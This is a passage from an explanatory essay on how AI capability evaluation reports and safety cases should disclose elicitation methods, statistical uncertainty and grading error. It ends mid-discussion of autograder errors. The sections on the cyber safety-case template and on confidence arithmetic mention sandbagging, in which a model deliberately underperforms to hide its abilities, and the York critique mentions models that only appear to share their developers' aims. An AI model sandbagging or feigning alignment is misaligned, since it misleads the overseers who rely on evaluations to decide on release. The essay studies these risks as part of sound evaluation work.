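# Disclosing the reliability and validation of data in AI capability evaluation reports

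## Evaluation reports, safety cases and the data they rest on

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers, government institutes and independent testing groups publish the results in evaluation reports, which companies and regulators use when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Most readers never see the tests, so they depend on the evaluators to disclose where the test questions came from, how they ran the model and marked its answers, which checks they made, and where the results stop applying. Disclosure matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyber-attacks or working with pathogens, because a low score there can be grounds for releasing a model without extra safeguards.

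### Who writes the documents, and for whom

The first of these formats was the model card, a record of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to accompany every released machine-learning model. Researchers had shown that commercial computer-vision systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only after companies put the systems to use. The proposed card had nine sections, including the model's intended uses, the test data, results for separate groups, and caveats. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues already wanted card writers to explain why they had chosen their test data and how they had estimated uncertainty, for instance by averaging five runs. They also recognized that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and doubted that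 any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards. The format became common enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 32,000 cards.

Developers of large general-purpose models now publish longer documents called model cards or system cards. System cards usually also cover the safeguards and tools around the model. Customers read these documents to decide whether to use the model, and regulators and researchers read them to judge its risks. Developers also use the same test results for internal decisions. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes evaluations as the foundation of the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under which a model's test performance determines the safeguards it needs.

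Outside evaluators, including government bodies, commercial testing firms and academic groups, also write reports. They can check whether a system performs as its developer claims or test it against criteria independent of those claims, according to *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, Canada's industry department, distinguishes three audiences for evaluators' findings: the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The guidance also calls on evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer, since a tester who depends on the developer for money or access has reasons to be lenient.

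A safety case uses such results as evidence in an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from safety-critical industries, where a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer writes the case, an internal team or an outside party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways already require an approved case before they grant a licence. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the central claim is that the model lacks the capability to cause catastrophic harm (an inability argument). The evidence includes an evaluation report, so a fault in the report's data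 is also a fault in the safety case.

### From a test item to a claim about risk

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 83 out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is invented, but the steps from a single question to a statement about danger are typical.

Each of the hundred items describes an experiment that went wrong, such as a cell culture that keeps dying, and the model has to name the likely cause. A reader needs to know who wrote the items, how they chose them, who checked the answer key, and whether anyone had published the items before the test. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a published item may be in the training data, and the model may then answer it correctly from memory. The date an item was written can also matter, because the correct answer may change over time. ISED gives the example of a question about the current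 Prime Minister of Canada.

The evaluators then put the item into a prompt. The same student may get quite different marks on a question depending on whether the examiner allows reference books, scratch paper and three attempts. The corresponding choices for an AI model are called elicitation. They cover the wording of the prompt, the tools, the amount of computing, the number of attempts, any extra training (fine-tuning) and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in steps. Evaluators who choose badly can miss a capability that the model has, an error known as under-elicitation. To interpret the 83, the reader needs the prompt, the tools, the version of the model and its settings. Paskov and colleagues found in 2024 that no protocol governed how evaluators used or documented scaffolds, fine-tuning and prompting, although all of these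 can change results substantially.

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten runs of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gave noisy results even though the test didn't change. The reader needs to know how many times the evaluators ran each item and which answer they counted. The report also needs to explain how they scored refusals. A developer may have trained its model to decline questions about pathogens, and if the evaluators count those refusals as wrong answers, the total doesn't show whether the model refused or didn't know the answer.

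People or an autograder (a second model or a program) then grade the model's answers. If people did, the reader needs the instructions they were given. If an autograder did, the reader needs its version and prompt, how often people checked its grades, and how often they disagreed with them. A grader that rewards length and confidence will make the same mistake on every long, confident answer, so adding more test items does not correct it.

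The score is the sum of the grades, but calculating it involves choosing how to combine repeated runs and what to do with runs that crashed. Another hundred questions of the same kind would also have produced a somewhat different score. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89 for a score of 83 out of 100.

So far the result covers only one set of questions. "The model can troubleshoot laboratory work" is a broader, capability claim. To accept it, a reader needs a definition of the skill and a reason to think that these questions represent it. It also helps to have a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. A score of 83 is impressive if experienced technicians score 60, but not if students score 95.

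The risk claim goes further still. Suppose the developer's safety policy sets a rule-out threshold of 90, below which the company treats the dangerous capability as absent. The 83 then becomes evidence that the model would give little help to a novice who wanted to make a biological weapon. The reader needs to know why the threshold is 90, why written questions can stand in for help in the laboratory, and whether such novices would have better tools than the evaluators used. Which errors matter most also depends on what the score is used to show. When it is used to show that a capability is absent, the main worry is errors that lower the score, such as a clumsy prompt, an overly strict grader or a mistaken answer key. If the developer had advertised the same 83 to pharmaceutical companies as proof of skill, the greater worry would be leaked test items, which can raise the score.

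### Relevance, reliability and validity

At each step, most of what the reader needs to know about the data is how relevant and how reliable they are. Relevance is how much the data bear on the claim they are cited for. Reliability is how free they are of error and how consistent they would be if someone repeated the test. The score of 83 could be a highly reliable result on written questions but have little relevance to what a novice could do in a laboratory.

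Chemical safety assessment has used the terms reliability and relevance since the 1990s. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2011) has companies judge each study by both and give the most weight to the most relevant and reliable studies. To judge relevance, companies ask whether the tested substance represents the one they want to register, and whether the species and dose were appropriate. The counterparts for an AI model would be whether the evaluators tested the version that the developer released, and with the tools its users will have. Reliability has a scale of four grades: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and "not assignable", for studies with too little experimental detail to judge. Relevance has no such scale, and in practice it gets less attention as a result. Ingre-Khans,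 Ågerstrand and colleagues (2018) examined the safety files for 60 chemicals and concluded that the system concentrated on reliability and overlooked relevance.

In psychometrics, the science of mental and educational tests, reliability has a narrower meaning. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines it as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test, or raters. Bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability at all, as *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) explains. For example, a wrong answer key that lowers a model's score by five marks on every run does not make the score less consistent. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, applies this narrower meaning to AI, so an evaluator who calls a result reliable may mean only that it is repeatable.

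Even that claim is incomplete until the evaluator states what changed between repetitions. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a replication is correct for all purposes. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day, but calculates a reliability coefficient from a single sitting. The calculation leaves out the variation between days and will probably overstate the reliability. An AI evaluator makes a similar mistake by running the same hundred items five times to show that the model would score 83 on a hundred new items.

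Validation means checking that a test, its grading and its set-up measure what the report's authors claim. Lane (2023), in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, describes it as gathering evidence for a particular interpretation and use of scores, so nobody can validate a test once for every purpose. For example, evidence that the troubleshooting test ranks models correctly does not show that 90 is a safe threshold.

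Paskov and colleagues offer a more detailed vocabulary. Their working paper had not been through formal peer review, and they present its four properties as a starting point for standards in the European Union:

- Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method. If a slight rewording of the items moves the score from 83 to 70, the wording is part of what the test measured.
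- External validity is the extent to which a result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Their counterexample is Meta's safety testing of its Llama 3 model, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The tests did not allow for users who remove the safeguards, which is cheap to do by fine-tuning.
- Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results again from the same data, code, methods and conditions.
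- Portability is the ability of other organisations to run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is said to measure. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, while ISED lists the two separately. The difference matters little as long as evaluators address both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates construct validity with mathematics, saying that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and have no interest in its score on one mathematical benchmark (a standard test set).

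That inference is often weak. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of their subject or none at all, and almost half had no reported construct validation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure different things, two reasoning tests should agree on the ranking more closely than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Instead, rankings agreed as closely between capabilities as within them. This may be because the strongest models are strong at nearly everything, so the finding does not make the benchmarks worthless, but it does make a test's name poor evidence of which capability produced the score.

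### Complete, sound, safe

Whether an evaluation report is complete, whether the evaluation was sound, and whether the model is safe are separate questions. Evaluators can describe a bad test in full, including its ambiguous items and its single, poorly worded prompt, so that readers can see it was bad. They can also run a careful test but publish only the score, which does not give readers enough information to judge the test.

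In the chemical files, assessors sometimes confused how well a study was reported with how well it was done. Ingre-Khans and colleagues read 349 summaries of toxicity studies and found that companies had sometimes graded a study as unreliable because its documentation was thin. They objected that thin documentation makes a study harder to judge but doesn't show that the experiment went wrong. Other studies may have been graded too highly. For 70 of the 107 summaries with the top grade, the only justification was that the study had followed an official test guideline or the rules of good laboratory practice. In another case, a company reported that a study had followed both but that its main result was questionable. The sample was exploratory, and a quarter of the summaries concerned one chemical, so the proportions may not hold for other files. The same confusion could easily occur in AI,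 where an evaluator can name a well-known benchmark and a standard testing tool and offer no further justification.

Gaps in a report can also be deliberate and justified. Publishing the items of a weapons-related test could help someone build a weapon, and publishing any test risks putting it into the next model's training data. ISED advises evaluators who withhold sensitive items to disclose how they created and validated the dataset, with a general description and perhaps some synthetic examples.

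Whether an evaluation is sound is a separate question from whether the model is safe, since a sound evaluation may well show that a model is dangerous. A model with a high score on the troubleshooting test may still be safe enough if it has effective safeguards and a small group of vetted users. A low score applies to the model as the evaluators equipped it, but users keep finding better prompts and building better scaffolds after release. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a margin for a year of such improvements, and the developer has to prepare a new case once they have used up that margin.

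## The argument that a safety claim needs evidence of known quality

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objective, evidence, and argument. The margin for later improvements belongs to the scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds, including the model version, its safeguards, who can use it, and which changes would require a new case. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch, the model's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths has to stay below one in ten million. The evidence consists of test results and other observations, along with an account of how people produced and checked them. The argument connects the evidence to the objective and must include reasons why the evidence is relevant and sufficient.

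An objective has to concern an outcome. A developer that says it tested its model with the best available methods has described a process, and still has to argue that the model is safe. This distinction is one reason safety cases spread. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the older approach, which only required firms to follow design rules, gave them little incentive to assess the safety of the whole system.

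The developer bears the burden of proof, because a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. A gap in an evaluation report therefore counts against release. For example, if the report omits the tools that the evaluators gave the model, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, even though the omission isn't evidence that it is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim and to verify some of the evidence themselves, for instance by rerunning some of the tests. They also suggest that system cards already make inability arguments without setting out the steps.

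### From a feared attack to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps in full for a safety claim about cyber-attacks. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Wherever a step depends on an assumption, the template records that assumption as a side-claim.

The safety case's top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure a model's risk reliably enough to compare it with one. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Evaluators can test for conventional attacks, so a low test score supports only that part of the case. The developer has to watch for novel attacks after release,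 revise the safety case when they appear, and be ready to take the model offline.

The risk models come next, and each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The fear is that the AI model would make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. The developer should test at least the risk models that demand the least skill, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others.

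The argument relies on two assumptions about relevance. The first is that the developer has thought of the right attacks, although governments keep some methods secret. The second is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for an AI model as for a person. This second assumption needs its own support, because a model might fail at something that novices manage and still be useful to an expert.

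Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, practical exercises that should predict success in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding weaknesses and another exploiting them. To set a passing score, the evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search.

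The relevance of the evidence depends mostly on this step, and the template has separate claims for the tasks and for the passing score. Experiments or expert judgement can support both claims. However, volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers, and evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Combining the scores can also hide a capability. A model that is excellent at finding weaknesses but very poor at exploiting them would have a middling average, yet it could be very useful to someone who already knows how to exploit them. Goemans and colleagues assume, without support, that the tasks and the passing score are the only aspects that matter.

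The evaluators then choose how to run the exercises. They can let the model work alone, give it a human overseer who offers hints, or run an uplift experiment, which measures how much better people perform with the model's help. Each set-up covers a different route to harm. An attacker with some programming skill could build a scaffold around the model and achieve more than someone using a chat window, so an uplift experiment that gives participants only a chat window could miss that danger. From this step on, the case depends on the assumption that the evaluators equipped the model at least as well as the attacker would.

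The final step is the result that the model scored no higher than the apprentices. (A model that tied with them would pass, even though the risk claim requires the non-expert to stay below the apprentices' level.) A second reviewer can check the result for mistakes. A side-claim is that there was no under-elicitation, which the template divides into "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the evaluators didn't try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below its ability.

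How hard evaluators must work to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a non-expert, while a safety case about hostile states requires the best known methods. To meet the higher standard, evaluators would improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds on a separate set of practice tasks, stopping only when they saw no more spurious failures and further work brought little gain. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to document this work and submit the record, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review.

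Even careful work leaves doubts, because people who discover better methods may keep them private, and a state may have a secret collection of software vulnerabilities with which to fine-tune the model. The proposed remedy is a conservative threshold, so that some improvement after release doesn't immediately create a dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues considered the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. For later models, they suggested fine-tuning on correct solutions as a check, since such training would make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability, but they accepted that the check could fail. They also assumed that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

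In the template, each step from the score to the conclusion that the cyber risk is acceptable rests on assumptions. The elicitation must have been adequate for the low score to show that the model couldn't do the exercises. The exercises and the passing score must have been relevant for that inability to show that the model couldn't help the non-expert. And the developer must have chosen the right risk models and be able to handle novel attacks for the cyber risk to be acceptable on that basis.

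### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

The string hidden in a capture-the-flag exercise is usually random, so a model can't guess it. If the model returns the string, and nobody leaked it or left a shortcut, the model can solve that exercise, even if the prompt was clumsy and the model failed nine times before. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the evaluators gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon. Good elicitation is therefore essential only for showing that a capability is absent. Relevance matters for both successes and failures, because performance on an exercise may be weak evidence of whether the model could attack a power station.

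In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 AI models have a dangerous capability, so the chance that a given model has it is 0.30 before any test. Of the 700 models without the capability, 95%, or 665, get a low score. If the elicitation is strong, only 5% of the 300 capable models, or 15, also score low. The chance that a model with a low score has the capability is then 15 in 680, or about 0.02.

If the elicitation is weak, half of the capable models score low. There are now 815 low scores, 150 of them from capable models, and the remaining chance is about 0.18. Both reports could print the same score, yet the risk is about eight times higher in the second case. In general, if *m* is the share of capable models that score low, the chance that a low-scoring model is capable is

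0.30 × *m* / (0.30 × *m* + 0.70 × 0.95).

The same reasoning gives the chance after a high score:

| Elicitation (illustrative) | Capable models that score low | Chance of capability after a low score | Chance of capability after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Weak | 50% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Useless | 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Weak elicitation makes a high score only slightly less convincing. In the last row, capable models fail as often as harmless ones, so a failure doesn't change the estimated chance that a model is capable. Successful sandbagging would have this effect no matter how many exercises the evaluators ran.

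Nobody knows *m* for a real test. To estimate it, evaluators would have to run the test on models they already knew to be capable and count how often it missed them. But there is reason to expect that *m* is sometimes large, because Goemans and colleagues cite several studies in which tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning greatly improved a model's performance.

The example also shows the effect of a conservative threshold. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for a "low" score, so that under weak elicitation only 20% of capable models fall below it instead of half. Fewer harmless models will fall below it too, say 80% instead of 95%. The chance that a model with a low score is capable drops from 0.18 to about 0.10, and the number of harmless models that the developer wrongly treats as dangerous rises from 35 to 140. A lower threshold can partly make up for weak elicitation, but it causes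 more false alarms, and the developer can't know how far to lower it without some idea of *m*.

### Doubts, defeaters and the arithmetic of confidence

The cyber template marks each claim as true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how confident a decision-maker could be in a whole safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first makes the positive case, then searches for reasons it might be wrong, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

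For the positive case, reviewers weigh each piece of evidence by comparing their belief before and after seeing it. This prevents a developer from crediting a test with confidence the developer had before running it. In the example above, the belief that a model is harmless starts at 0.70. After a low score, it rises by 0.28 if the elicitation was strong but by only 0.12 if the elicitation was weak.

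A second piece of evidence adds most when it differs in kind from the first. Suppose a second team repeats the weak test, which misses half of the capable models. If the team reuses the same prompts and tools and misses the same models, the risk stays at 0.18. If it works independently and makes unrelated mistakes, two low scores reduce the risk to about 0.11. The reader needs to know how both teams elicited the model's abilities to tell which case applies.

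Assurance 2.0 calls a reason for doubt a defeater, and there are three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that another team got the model to pass the test. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a finding that the grader rejected correct answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. Under-elicitation is an undercutting defeater because the model's low score is accurate but does not show that the model lacks the skill.

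Until someone investigates an open defeater and shows it to be wrong, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the model is safe to release. If the defeater is correct, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Only a minor doubt may remain as a residual risk, and someone has to assess and explicitly accept that risk. A missing account of elicitation methods is too serious to treat as a minor doubt, so the developer would have to provide one or give up the conclusion.

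Barrett and colleagues do not separately judge whether elicitation can be good enough. They note that the claim about the score follows with certainty from the recorded result, so the doubt lies in the side-claims. They also estimated the probability of the template's defeaters: 62% that evaluators cannot see all the improvements that others make to similar models, 73% that attackers with better data undermine the tests, and 19% that a model hides its abilities even under fine-tuning.

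These figures are weak evidence. They came from a panel of 50 copies of one small language model, GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a futurist. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten repetitions. Barrett and colleagues count this as a strength, but agreement among copies of one model shows that the estimates are repeatable and is little evidence that they are accurate. The researchers compared the panel with human forecasters on 100 questions about world events and found the panel better calibrated. Those questions had known outcomes, whereas no one has a record of how often attackers' secret data defeats an evaluation. The estimates also apply to the template before a developer had tried to answer the doubts.

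A second calculation is better supported because it depends mainly on arithmetic. It concerns the promise that the developer could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part of the case has seven components, including one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model down. Multiplying illustrative confidences of between 0.6 and 0.9 in the components gives a confidence of about 0.17 in the whole promise. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the components, gives zero confidence. To be 95% confident in the promise, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component.

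Multiplication assumes that the components are independent and all necessary. It also gives a lower total to a developer that states more of its assumptions, because there are more numbers to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals to compare versions of an argument, but advise against reading them as real probabilities. Barrett and colleagues agree, and cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such numbers negatively and one viewed them positively.

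Even if these objections hold, when an argument needs every one of its steps, its conclusion cannot be more certain than the least certain step. If a reviewer is only 70% confident that the elicitation was adequate, better exercises or a second check of the marking cannot raise their confidence in the inability argument above 70%. To do that, the developer would need another argument that did not depend on elicitation.

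### The objection from safety engineering

Most safety cases for AI models lack such a line of argument, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique by three researchers at the University of York. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The researchers find that in the AI cases, developers mostly finish a model, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

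They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also criticize the cyber template for basing its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan, without explaining why these are enough. The criticism is fair, because monitoring might help a developer respond to a novel attack but can't show that the model poses no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could arrive faster than the developer could react, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

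The earlier papers support a good reply. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document, which the developer should start while planning a training run and keep updating after release. They also warn decision-makers not to rely on early cases until the methods are more robust. Goemans and colleagues restrict their template to decisions about release, call it a proof of concept, and say that it doesn't guarantee safety. They wanted to write down an argument that developers were already making implicitly, so that others could find its faults.

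Events have supported them on that last point. The York researchers could name the faulty step because the template labels it C2.2. Barrett and colleagues had expanded the same step a year earlier, adding the missing sub-claims about how quickly the developer would react. Their version was hypothetical, and it produced a discouraging figure of 0.17. But it turned a vague assurance into a list of promises that people could dispute one by one, which would have been much harder with an ordinary system card.

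The reply is less successful against the complaint about timing. Advice to start early does not change what an inability argument contains, and the cyber template has no place for evidence about how the developer trained the model. That omission matters because such evidence would be different in kind from a test score. If a developer had removed material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, for example, that would be a reason, independent of the evaluators' prompts, to expect low scores on a biology test. By the reasoning of Assurance 2.0, it would add more than another test of the same type. It would still be far from conclusive, since filters miss things and models can combine harmless facts.

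The York researchers offer their own outline, centred on two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards. The researchers take their evidence from published research rather than the records of an actual model, so the outline shows how a fuller case would be organized but not whether a developer could complete one. They acknowledge in their critique that existing tests are rigorous, and a fuller case would still need such evaluations.

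### What disclosure can add

More disclosure would address part of the criticism, but it cannot improve a test that is already over. In the earlier example, suppose the report gives a low score without describing elicitation, and the reader thinks strong and weak elicitation were equally likely. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 0.11. A full account of the methods would change the reader's estimate to 0.02 if elicitation was strong, or to 0.18 if it was weak.

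Before opening the full report, the reader has no reason to expect it to be reassuring, because the average over all the low-scoring models is still 0.11. Disclosure lets the reader tell well-tested models from badly tested ones. It gives grounds for confidence if the testing was good and shows that confidence was unjustified if the testing was poor. Both findings are useful to someone deciding on a release, since a developer that learns its elicitation was weak can rerun the test.

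Developers whose work was poor benefit from staying silent about it, because a reader who assumes average quality will overrate them. A suspicious reader could instead treat silence as a sign of weak elicitation and move towards 0.18. This would be unfair to a developer that tested well but withheld its methods for security reasons. Such a developer would need another way to earn trust, such as a review by people with access to the details.

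How much confidence a report can justify also depends on what it discloses. The statement "We used state-of-the-art elicitation" gives readers nothing to check. Publishing the score after each round of improvements to the elicitation would be more useful. If the scores on the practice tasks were 40, 55 and 68, the evaluators stopped while performance was still rising rapidly, and a low final score would be poor evidence that the model lacks the capability. If they were 40, 43 and 43, the methods the evaluators tried had probably reached their limit. Readers would still need a list of those methods, because a different approach might have raised the score further.

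Even an accurate description should also be reviewed critically. Barrett and colleagues note that developers who build a case for their own product are likely to look for evidence in its favour, and they recommend appointing people inside and outside the company to look for flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved gave part of the credit to the reviewers' different mindset, because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Reviewers of an AI model could do similar work only if the developer gave them the transcripts, the record of elicitation, and enough time and access to repeat some of the tests.

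Some doubts would remain even then. Evaluators can't disclose a method that nobody has invented yet, or describe the private data of a hostile state. But they can say which attackers they considered, what resources they assumed, and how much room they left below the threshold for later improvements. A decision-maker could then recognize when an attacker had better tools than the evaluators allowed for, and withdraw the claim that the model was incapable.

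## Errors in the numbers: sampling, grading and faulty test items

A low score can mislead because elicitation was weak, but it can also be inaccurate. Evaluators ask a limited set of questions, graders make mistakes, some test items are faulty, and analysts must choose among several reasonable calculations. A larger test reduces only the error from limited questions, so readers need to know what the evaluators did about each problem.

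### Sampling error

In the invented test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model answered 83 of 100 items correctly. On another hundred items of the same kind, it might have scored 80 or 86. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For items marked right or wrong, it is

√(score × (1 − score) / number of items) = √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76% to 90%. If evaluators repeated the test with many new sets of items, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true success rate on items of this kind.

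ISED's interval for the same score, 74% to 89%, matches a different formula, the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make a score of 83 unsurprising. The usual interval ends at 90.4% and the Wilson interval at 89.1%. The difference is small, but the developer's rule-out threshold was 90, which falls between them, so an evaluator who doesn't name the formula could pick the more convenient one.

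Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova compared formulas for calculating error bars on 80,000 simulated tests in *Position*, a paper on small benchmarks. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent for small tests. The usual formula performs worst when a model solves nothing. For 0 correct out of 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluators had proved that the model never succeeds, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. This matters for arguments that a model lacks a capability, which may rest on a few long, difficult tasks that the model failed.

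Suppose a newer model scores 87 on the same hundred items. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +14 points, so the newer model could be slightly worse. Each model would need about 610 items before the interval for a four-point difference excluded zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models item by item. The models tend to get the same items wrong, and the comparison removes this shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula halves the variance of the difference.

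Even this method can't establish that a model scoring 87 is better than one scoring 83. The evidence would be strongest if the newer model correctly answered every item the older one did, plus four more. But if the models were equally good, the same model would still get all four of the differing items right one time in eight.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If five questions concern the same failed experiment, a model may get all five wrong for the same reason, so they provide less information than five independent questions would. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

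For the invented test, the evaluators could write: "The model answered 83 of 100 independent items correctly (95% Wilson interval 74% to 89%). The newer model answered 87 correctly, but this test cannot distinguish between the two models."

### Variation between items and between runs

A score can support a claim about the items in the test or about a wider population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on the test items benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy. The report, also known as AI 800-3, comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer that wants to check whether an update made the model worse on a fixed set of questions. A safety case usually needs generalized accuracy, because the problems an attacker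 wants to solve won't be the ones in the test.

The two claims have different margins of error. If evaluators run each of *n* items *K* times, Miller's formulas give the variance of the average score as

(*V*<sub>items</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub> / *K*) / *n*.

Here *V*<sub>items</sub> is the variance of the model's success rate between items, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is the average variance between runs of the same item. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. For a claim that doesn't generalize beyond these items, the *V*<sub>items</sub> term drops out.

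In Miller's example, the model's success rates on different items range evenly from 0 to 1, which makes *V*<sub>items</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>runs</sub> 1/6. For a test of 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Runs per item | Claim about similar items | Claim about these 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

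When a score is used to make a claim about similar items, repeated runs of the same 100 items soon do little to reduce the standard error. It cannot fall below 2.9 points however many runs are added, while running 400 items once would give 2.5. An evaluator who treated five runs of 100 items as 500 separate items would report a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 3.4.

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same items each time or on different ones. Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, make this point in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They are mainly concerned with users who need dependable software. But for dangerous capabilities, occasional success may be enough, because an attacker who can recognize a working answer can keep trying until the model produces one.

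AI 800-3 also proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other sciences already use. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty, treating the items as a random sample from a wider population. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

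According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the method gave scores similar to those from simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the developer of the higher-scoring model could correctly claim that it beat the other on the benchmark, but not that it was better at that kind of question.

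The method also separates variance between runs of the same question from variance between questions, which an average score does not show. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments were valid. Results on the table task varied less from run to run but more from question to question.

On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. If the second explanation is right, it weakens the cyber template's assumption that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

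The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators have to disclose and check. All these calculations also hold the prompt fixed, although a different prompt could change the score. Evaluators could report: "The model averaged 83% over five runs of each of 100 items, and the standard error of 3.2 points covers the choice of items and the variation between runs."

### Grading errors

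Suppose an autograder passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and it passes 150 of a model's 1,000 answers. The reported score is 15%, but the true score is probably about 7%. With 71 correct answers and 929 wrong ones, the autograder would pass about 57 of the correct ones and 93 of the wrong ones, so most of the answers it passed would be wrong.

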